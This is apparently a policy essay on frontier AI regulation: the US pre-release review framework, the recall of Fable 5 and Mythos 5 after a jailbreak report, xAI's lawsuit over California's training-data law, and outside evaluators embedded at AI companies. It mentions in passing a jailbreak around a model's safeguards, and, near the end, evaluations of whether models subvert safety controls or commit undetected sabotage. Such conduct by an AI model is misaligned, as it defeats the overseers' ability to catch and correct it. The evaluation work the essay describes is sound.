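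The case for keeping a model's weights, its security measures and the details of dangerous tests secret is strong, but the case for keeping the regulator's own conduct secret is much weaker. The Commission could publish the names of the companies it questioned, the deadlines and whether each company answered on time without revealing trade secrets. Outsiders and the companies themselves could then judge whether the AI Office was treating cooperative companies better than evasive ones.

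## The United States federal framework for access before release

In 2026 the US federal government began examining frontier models before their release, under a framework that it had still not published by November. Developers hand over their models, but officials do not disclose their criteria. By contrast, a company under investigation by the European Commission can read the rules. The US case shows how one-sided transparency can affect relations between developers and regulators, though it covers only a few months and a handful of companies.

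### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process for models with advanced hacking abilities:

1. Security agencies design classified tests of a model's cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
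2. A developer may ask officials whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and officials choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen their own defences.

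The order counts the 30 days back from the date a developer plans to supply its partners, although press accounts often count them back from public release. A developer that planned to supply its partners on 1 September would give officials access from 2 August. The order does not limit the time between supplying partners and releasing to the public.

The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Heath (2026) explained in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that a mandatory licence would have needed authority from Congress. A closing clause, standard in executive orders, says the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer can't use the order to contest the NSA's classification of a model.

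The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed before the order to give the federal standards agency access to major models before and after release. Those agreements had not led to disputes like those that followed the order.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
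| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models and Anthropic withdraws them |
| 26 June | Commerce allows selected US organisations to use Mythos 5; OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for selected organisations, 19 days after the withdrawal |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 generally, 13 days after the preview began |
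| 4 August | Officials review the framework with companies and say they will not publish it |
| 30 October | The government withholds every record it has found about the framework |

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, and Mythos had fewer because only trusted cybersecurity partners could use it. Three days after launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both to all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

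The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company had to work out which report had prompted the order. It later tested the findings and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same software flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government published no assessment to compare it with.

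Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work. The company promised officials earlier access to models and safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The pressure therefore got the government more information. But Anthropic had already let the government test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and this did not protect it from an overnight recall. In Scholz's game, a recall despite cooperation lowers the reward for cooperating.

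The legal basis for the recall was also shaky. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, but had never issued one this broad for an AI model. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet it covered all foreign nationals.

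It is also unclear whether using a chatbot counts as receiving an export. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce's best reply is probably that foreign laboratories can use a model's answers to train a copy. Another company, Legion Legaltech, challenged the directive in court on 23 June, while Anthropic complied and negotiated.

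### OpenAI's limited launch

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before it launched. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a release in advance. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and had expected a broader staggered release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI could offer the preview to only about 20 companies.

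OpenAI said in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff more bluntly in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, and that it was complying because it thought doing so was the fastest route to a broad release.

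In July, CNBC reported that the White House was taking over decisions about who could use new models from both companies. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, summarised the report and an official's response that participation was voluntary and that the White House did not provide "approvals for AI releases". The new arrangement ran through a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. The June order had described a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, and had said that developers and officials would choose trusted partners together. If CNBC's sources were right, officials were now making that choice alone.

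### A rulebook that only some companies have seen

Officials went through the framework with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others on 4 August, then told them it would stay private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, reported the main leaked details. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies carry out the review. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

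That last condition could burden developers, since they use their newest models in their own research. It would also close a gap in most disclosure laws, which focus on models that customers can use. The framework leaves out open models, which looks like a weakness if the aim is to stop dangerous releases. Unlike a closed model, an open model cannot be withdrawn once thousands of people have copied its weights.

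Smaller companies had more basic complaints. Semafor reported concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. Nolan (2026) found in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some makers of open models disliked being exempt because they feared customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

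The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It asked for the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority for the process. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government withheld all 30 records, totalling 60 pages, in full. One was the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. The government relied partly on an exemption for classified material and partly on one for internal government communications. The second exemption does not fit well, because officials had already discussed the rules with companies.

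The government has also reduced what it publishes about individual models. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the June order. In the game models of Balabanova and colleagues, users cannot reward good oversight if they cannot see whether regulators do their job. Under the federal framework, even the companies under review can see very little of what regulators do.

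### Is this de facto licensing?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues, roughly, that a government request isn't really voluntary when the government has just shown it can force a company to comply. It bases this argument on a series of events. The Commerce Department showed that it could take a popular model off the market overnight. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit a launch, and OpenAI agreed. The company then waited for what Axios called a "green light" before releasing the model broadly.

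The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank with little sympathy for the Trump administration. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a later Lawfare article, makes the same case but is by the same author, so the two are not independent. But some of the president's allies had earlier reached a similar view. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, reportedly warned in May that voluntary vetting would work as a de facto licence and that a future president could make it compulsory. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump then postponed signing the order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also called the result de facto licensing.

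The White House's denial and Altman's memo can both be true. No law required OpenAI to wait, so officials had no legal approval to give, but OpenAI waited anyway, which is what de facto licensing means. A developer could disprove the claim of de facto licensing by releasing a powerful closed model against officials' wishes and suffering no penalty, but none appears to have tried. Some critics exaggerated. In June, Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, spoke of "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", but GPT-5.6 was generally available within two weeks.

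By then some companies wanted formal rules. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), retelling a Politico story, reported that executives considered the case-by-case approach more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association saw "a real need for a formal process". Most of the executives spoke anonymously, and Anthropic had wanted a statutory process all along, so it is unclear how far the industry had moved. Large companies may also favor formal rules because smaller rivals find them harder to meet.

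Politico's sources also said that companies were afraid to press the White House for clarity in case it retaliated with export controls. One adviser said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells". This relationship is adversarial even without lawsuits. Anthropic and OpenAI both complied and described their work with the government in friendly terms, but a company that fears punishment has good reason to do so.

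### The case for discretion

Officials had a serious reason to act quickly. If a jailbreak unlocked Mythos's hacking abilities for any subscriber, criminals could have used them within hours. Ordinary rulemaking would have been far too slow, and a fixed definition written in 2025 might have missed the abilities that mattered in 2026. Dean Ball, who wrote the administration's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, called the concerns "100 percent legitimate", although he thought officials were probably overreacting. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

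Some secrecy is easy to defend too. If the NSA published its tests, attackers would learn which abilities worry the government, and developers could train their models to pass. The European Commission also guards against that second risk.

But these arguments apply only to the tests and the first few days of an emergency. They do not explain why officials would hide the length of a review, the office that decides or the legal authority for the process, because an attacker learns nothing useful from these. They also do not explain why Anthropic received so little detail. Only Anthropic could repair Fable's safeguards, so keeping the evidence from it probably delayed the repair.

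### Hostility to Anthropic

Another explanation for the events of June is that the administration simply disliked Anthropic. Early in 2026, the company and the Defense Department fell out over how the military could use Anthropic's models in classified work. The department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reported that on 28 August a federal judge found the actions against the company, including the designation, "illegal and baseless". That ruling arose from the earlier dispute, so it is only indirect evidence about the export controls.

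The timing does not fit this explanation well. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use Mythos. The White House was also worried about the technology before the June dispute. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that officials opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to an earlier version of Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. The June alarm started with Amazon, which works with Anthropic on security, not with the Pentagon.

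OpenAI's experience is the best evidence that hostility was not the main cause. The company had signed its own contract with the Defense Department and was on much better terms with the administration, but officials restricted its model as well. A source told Axios that they did so because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities.

Hostility may still have affected how officials treated each company. OpenAI received a request after weeks of discussion, while Anthropic received an order on a Friday evening. Part of this difference arose because Fable was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not. Anthropic's finding that rival models could do the same things suggests unfair treatment, but officials may have feared that the jailbreak would also work on harder tasks, which only Fable could perform. Most likely, a real security concern prompted the intervention and bad relations made it harsher.

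Nobody outside the government can settle this, because the criteria are secret. If Commerce had published a standard for recalling a model, outsiders could have checked whether Fable and a rival's model each met it. An administration acting in good faith would have benefited most from such a standard, because it could have used it to answer the charge of retaliation.

### The September accord and state laws

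Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for all AI, on 29 September. The commitments are voluntary but have public deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

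Public deadlines are a clear improvement on the August framework, because journalists and rivals will notice if a company misses one. However, the auditors must be in place a month before the standards are due, so at first they may have no common standard to apply. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's old rules. Some of the six companies already had agreements with outside evaluators, so they may meet the deadline without changing much.

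The administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. After the Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state rules, President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so a general override needs an act of Congress, which the White House proposed in March 2026. *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* (2026), a news story republished by Senator Warren's office, described companies lobbying harder for federal legislation the day after Trump signed the June order, though the chance of any bill passing that year was shrinking.

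One national rule could reduce conflict by ending disagreements between states and sparing companies several sets of paperwork. But the federal framework works differently from the state laws it might replace. California relies on published plans and incident reports, while federal officials get access to the models and publish nothing. If Congress overrode the state laws without changing the framework, developers would have fewer regulators but also fewer published rules, and the public would lose most of the disclosures the states require.

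### Criteria, deadlines and appeal

The unpredictability of the delays, rather than their length, explains the industry's anger. Fable was unavailable for 19 days and GPT-5.6 had a restricted launch for 13, both less than the 30 days of access in the June order. A company can plan around a review with a known end, but neither Anthropic nor its customers knew whether the Fable ban would last a week or a year. Customers had already built Fable into their work, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 27 June reported that automated tasks froze midway when it disappeared.

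Developers also had no obvious way to appeal. The June order gives them no enforceable rights, and the export control statute exempts decisions under it from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Developers can still bring constitutional claims or argue that an agency exceeded its powers, but such cases are slow, so a company that could win in court after a year will usually do better by making concessions within two weeks.

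National security does not require this arrangement. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body, has long reviewed foreign purchases of American companies for security risks, and its reviews also often involve classified evidence.

| | Federal AI framework | Foreign investment review (CFIUS) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Classified threshold | Published regulations | Published threshold, with a presumption above 10^25 operations |
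| Deadline | Up to 30 days of access; no published date for a decision | Normally 45 days, 45 more for an investigation and 15 for the president | At least 21 days for the developer to reply to findings |
| Evidence the company sees | No published entitlement | Unclassified evidence, since a 2014 court ruling | Most documents, through outside advisers |
| Court review | No rights under the order | Courts can review the fairness of the process, but not the president's decision | EU courts can review fines |

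Under an AI review modeled on CFIUS, the government could keep its tests classified and still tell a developer when to expect a decision. Officials could show the evidence of a jailbreak to a few of the developer's employees with security clearances, who could start fixing it the same day. The government could keep the power to suspend a model immediately in an emergency, provided the suspension expired after a fixed period unless officials gave written reasons to extend it.

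## Lawsuits over compelled disclosure

A published state law is much easier to challenge in court than an informal federal request. On 29 December 2025, three days before California's AB 2013 took effect, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block it. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. It does not restrict what a model can do or require safety tests, so the only thing to dispute was the disclosure requirement.

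The law's 12 topics include where the data came from, roughly how much there is, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it. The law covers models released since January 2022. It sets no penalty of its own, but in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) expect California to enforce it through a general law on unfair competition, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation. xAI was presumably more concerned about disclosing the information than about the fines.

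### xAI's three objections

xAI set out its case in a court filing, *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Its first claim concerns property. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this can protect trade secrets. xAI argued that its data sources are valuable because rivals don't know them. A developer that found an unusual collection of legal documents, for example, would lose its advantage once competitors learned where to look. AB 2013 offers no compensation and no way to mark information as confidential.

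Under *Monsanto*, a company's claim depends partly on whether it could reasonably have expected its information to stay secret. xAI began developing models in 2023, before legislators introduced the bill in January 2024. That helps its claim for Grok-1, which it released in November 2023. The claim is weaker for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which it released in 2025, after the governor signed the law.

The second claim is that the law compels speech. The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, which can cover facts that a company would rather not disclose. xAI also accused California of favouring some viewpoints, because the law exempts models used only for security, aircraft or national defence.

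The third claim is that the law is too vague. It does not define "dataset", and xAI said it could not tell whether a "high-level summary" meant 100 words or 100 pages. The complaint has some merit, but opponents of the bill helped create the problem. Shen and colleagues traced the bill's amendments and found that an earlier version required "a description" of the data. Legislators weakened this to "a high-level summary" after critics raised concerns about trade secrets and feasibility, and this kind of concession can make it harder to tell when a company has complied.

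### When a state can make a company speak

American courts review compelled disclosure at roughly three levels of strictness, and the choice of level often decides the case.

| Review | What it usually covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Purely factual, uncontroversial information about a company's product or service | The duty is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome |
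| Intermediate | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Strict | Opinions and most non-commercial speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

A court would apply lenient review to a law that made a food company print the grams of sugar in a biscuit. But it would probably apply strict review if the law made the company say whether its biscuits encourage irresponsible eating, because the answer is an opinion on a contested subject.

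Lawyers call the lenient standard the *Zauderer* test, after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that xAI wants to limit the test to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising or form part of a commercial offer. This limit would also expose many ordinary financial, environmental and health disclosures to tougher review.

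The most relevant precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which another of Musk's companies challenged an earlier California law, AB 587. That law required large social media companies to publish their terms of service and send the state regular reports on how they moderated content, which the state would then publish. Assemblymember Jesse Gabriel, the law's author, called it "a pure transparency measure" in his office's *Author of AB 587 Issues Statement on Federal Court Decision* (2023). JURIST's *X loses preliminary injunction request against California content moderation law* (2023) reports that a district judge largely agreed and denied X's request to block the law.

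The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed that decision in September 2024. The disputed reports had to explain whether and how a company defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court accepted that a company's existing policies might count as commercial speech, but it thought the reports went further by making companies express views on politically controversial categories chosen by the state. It applied strict review, and the reporting duty failed. On appeal, X had not challenged the separate duty to publish its terms of service.

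### The district court's ruling on AB 2013

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's case continued. The fullest press account is PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

California had first argued that xAI had no right to sue because it faced no real threat. The judge disagreed, because xAI had posted a limited disclosure the day after filing its lawsuit and plainly wanted to say no more, and the state would not rule out enforcement. Official guidance might have avoided much of this dispute. Sokhansanj points out that if the Attorney General accepted summaries as general as OpenAI's, xAI would struggle to show that compliance meant giving up secrets.

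The property claim failed at this stage because xAI's allegations were mostly about the industry in general. xAI said that differences between datasets matter, but did not allege that it used data its rivals lacked or cleaned data in an unusual way. Proving a trade secret without revealing it is awkward, but xAI noted in its own motion that courts already issue protective orders for training data, so it could have asked to show the judge specific examples in confidence.

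xAI came closer to succeeding on its speech claim. The judge treated AB 2013 as a duty to address the public, which would normally get strict review unless the speech was commercial. He found that it probably was, because the summaries help people choose between competing products, and he applied intermediate review. He found it hard to believe xAI's claim that no consumer could use the information, but he did not have enough evidence to decide whether the law required more than necessary. He gave the vagueness claim less credit, noting that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

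The judge refused to block the law but found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", though not a likelihood, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026).

### What the appeal could change

xAI told the Ninth Circuit in May that the ruling was "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July, and the court was due to hear argument in November 2026.

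Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, wanted the judges to apply strict review, while California wanted lenient review. The district court had used intermediate review. A broad free-speech ruling for the company could endanger the disclosure duties in California's SB 53 and in the New York and Illinois laws. A ruling for the company on trade secrets or vagueness would probably threaten only AB 2013.

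California could also win in a way that encouraged more lawsuits. Under intermediate review, a state has to produce evidence that each disclosure serves its purpose and goes no further than necessary. A company could use that requirement to prolong a case even if it expected to lose. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief supporting California, told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could make laws pause and restart unpredictably. He still expected the courts to favour the state.

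Not every free-speech group accepted the company's free-speech argument. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate, useful information about commercial products.

### Which duties are most exposed

No court has settled how these tests apply to frontier AI, so the table below is a forecast based on the cases so far.

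| Duty | Content | Likely free-speech review | Trade-secret risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published dataset summary | Mostly facts | Lenient or intermediate | High if the law demands detail |
| Published risk assessment | Facts, predictions and judgements | Intermediate, possibly strict | Moderate, and lower if the law allows redactions |
| Confidential incident report | Mostly facts about a past event | Probably lenient | Low unless the agency publishes it |

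The published risk assessment is the disclosure most exposed to a free-speech challenge. It requires a developer to predict whether a model poses an acceptable risk of catastrophe, on which experts disagree, rather than just report a fact such as the model's 62% score on a hacking test. The developer could argue that the law forces it to endorse the state's view that such catastrophes are plausible, and *X Corp.* gives that argument some support.

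California would have a good defense of SB 53, because developers write their own safety plans and several published them voluntarily before the law required it. A company's assessment of its own product is also closer to ordinary commercial information than its definition of hate speech is. A law that made every developer rate its models on a state-written scale would be harder to defend.

California's climate laws offer a partial test. One requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and another requires them to report the financial risks they face from climate change. In its *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California denied a request to block either law on free-speech grounds. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked the requirement to report risks, but not the one to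 report emissions, while it considered the appeal. It did not explain why it treated them differently, so the ruling is only a hint that judges see more danger in forcing companies to publish judgements than measurements.

A confidential incident report is the safest of the three because it describes what happened and does not require the company to address the public. SB 53's incident reports and most of what developers send the EU's AI Office are of this kind. The government must actually keep the reports confidential, however. AB 587 also required reports to a government office, but that did not save the requirement, because the office would publish them. *Monsanto* gives governments a financial reason to maintain confidentiality. *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* (Yoo, 2024) notes that a government that passes on trade secrets it has received may have to compensate their owner.

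Legislators can reduce the legal risk by requiring developers to disclose test results, dates and decisions instead of broad opinions. But a test score means little to most readers without a judgement about what it implies, so the public may not get the information it most needs from the disclosures that are easiest to defend in court.

### Are the training-data summaries useful?

Shen and colleagues identify three fallacies in data transparency policy, each of which assumes disclosure will achieve more than it does. The first is a gap between a law's purpose and the information it requires. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether a dataset contains copyrighted material, but a novelist wants to know whether it contains a particular novel. To find out, the novelist would need a way to search the training data, which the law does not provide.

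The second gap is enforcement. A regulator usually can't verify a data summary by questioning the finished model, because a model may have learned from a document without reproducing it. Enforcement can fail badly even when a product is easy to test, as it has with food labels, the usual template for AI transparency. In random samples in 1994, US food regulators found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. From 1998 to 2008, they obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

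The third gap is between publishing information and changing anyone's behaviour. Customers may not understand a summary, or may find that every competing model uses similar data. A company can also meet the duty by making broad admissions. Google says in its summary that its datasets may include copyrighted material and that some include personal information, which is probably true but does little to help a reader judge any particular product.

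OpenAI's disclosure is similarly general. It lists public data, data from partners, information from users and trainers, and synthetic (computer-generated) data. Anthropic's is the most detailed of the three and includes more information about how the company acquired and processed data. Shen and colleagues concluded that none of the disclosures was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to lead to changes in training. Their paper appeared within weeks of the law taking effect, so it could not cover later improvements to the disclosures or later uses of them.

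More detailed summaries could help employers that buy AI hiring tools judge their risk of being sued, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, which is by supporters of California's case. Journalists and researchers could use them too. But there is little evidence so far that the posted summaries have given any of these groups information they could act on.

As in Europe, developers also have reason to stay vague, because details could help copyright owners sue them, and a $2,500 fine is a weak threat compared with a copyright lawsuit. These lawsuits can force developers to disclose more specific information, though not always reliably. In one case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material, and the judge called the idea that it had used only nine "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training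 Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

The more general the summaries California accepts, the weaker xAI's trade-secret claim becomes. But the state defends the law as a source of useful consumer information, and a few general paragraphs are poor evidence of that. Demanding more detail would strengthen the state's defence against the free-speech claim, but it would also strengthen xAI's trade-secret claim.

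### One company's lawsuit

xAI's case shows that a modest disclosure duty can lead to a constitutional fight, but not that the industry usually responds this way. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted summaries, and Sokhansanj noted in January that OpenAI and Anthropic had not sued.

Musk's companies also seem unusually willing to litigate. After X Corp.'s case against AB 587, xAI challenged Colorado's AI Act in April 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit* (2026). It also sued Minnesota over a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) reports that the court criticised the company for waiting almost three months after the law passed before suing. The Minnesota law has little to do with transparency, so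 xAI's lawsuits may reflect its attitude to state regulation in general.

The other developers may not accept AB 2013 even though they have not sued. They could comply by writing very little, and if xAI wins a broad ruling, they will benefit without having paid for the case or angered the state. Their position would become clearer if California rejected their summaries as too vague and they had to choose between adding detail and going to court.

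## Voluntary disclosure and outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers published information about their models before any law required it, and a few now let outside evaluators work in their offices. These voluntary arrangements are a baseline for judging what a legal duty adds. They also show whether a developer keeps cooperating with people who criticise it in public, although developers can accept evaluators more easily than regulators because evaluators can't fine them.

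### What companies disclose without a law

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers launched in October 2023, scores developers on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The index measures openness rather than good conduct. For example, a developer earns a point for disclosing the wages it pays for data labour, however low they are.

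| Edition | Developers scored | Average score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched for public information |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same indicators, but developers submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | New indicators and a higher bar for some old ones |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change in method. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, developers released new information on an average of about 17 indicators each while taking part. Academics with no legal power therefore obtained a fair amount of information from companies by asking specific questions and promising to publish the answers. But the companies that agreed to submit reports may have been the more open ones.

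The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a drop of 17 points, but that year's test was harder and included new companies such as xAI and Midjourney. Comparing companies within the same year avoids this problem. In 2025, IBM scored 95 and Meta scored 31 (down from 60 the year before). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. IBM's score shows that near-complete disclosure is possible, though IBM sells mainly to businesses and probably risks less by disclosing than a company competing to build the most capable model.

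*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies revealed least about their training data, their computing and how people use their models after release. xAI went to court to protect its training data, and several developers were slow to summarise theirs in Europe. Compulsory disclosure seems to start causing conflict at about the point where companies stop disclosing voluntarily.

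Promises to a government produced a similar pattern. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. The commitments included having outsiders test their models, protecting the models' weights and reporting publicly on what the models could and could not do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on their public conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only slightly above half. The average for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

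A company that published nothing about its excellent security would still have scored zero, and the White House had no inspectors to distinguish it from a company that left its weights unprotected. The commitments caused very little conflict, but they set no penalty and gave nobody the job of checking compliance.

### The evaluator agreements of late 2026

Evaluators can check some of what a company says about itself, but until recently the company usually controlled what they published. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under similar terms. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

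In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge, though Anthropic began first. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It would instead let evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

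Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that their access to internal systems is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic has no veto over their risk analyses.

OpenAI announced its own agreements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

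| | METR's earlier reviews | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A model or an internal risk report | Internal tools and systems, much like an employee's | On site, within rules agreed for each assessor |
| Scope | One model or part of one report | Risk assessment across the company | A separate subject for each assessor |
| Redaction | Company could remove anything | Company may require narrow redactions | Company may redact confidential information |
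| Publication | Company approval needed | No company veto | Independent, but the company may request a delay |
| Funding | METR took no payment | METR takes no payment but uses free tokens | METR takes no money from AI companies |

The tokens are free use of the company's models, which METR needs for its research.

OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks than METR has at Anthropic. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look at training, tests, the models OpenAI uses internally, and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

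NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the programme much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but praised the choice of assessors. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, whose deadline for outside auditors was weeks away, and did not mention Altman's broader pledge.

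There are decent reasons to start small. OpenAI can limit the damage if an outsider's laptop is stolen, and four groups with different skills may notice more than one group would. But a narrow scope can make a reassuring result meaningless. Suppose an assessor can read the logs of a model's safety tests but not of its everyday work inside the company. If the assessor finds no sabotage in the test logs, it still won't know whether the model committed sabotage during its everyday work.

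Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". On 4 December, less than three weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits might leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. Under June's terms, OpenAI could have kept that disagreement private. The new terms therefore produced more visible conflict, but they also gave readers advance reason to discount a clean result.

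### METR's findings on Anthropic

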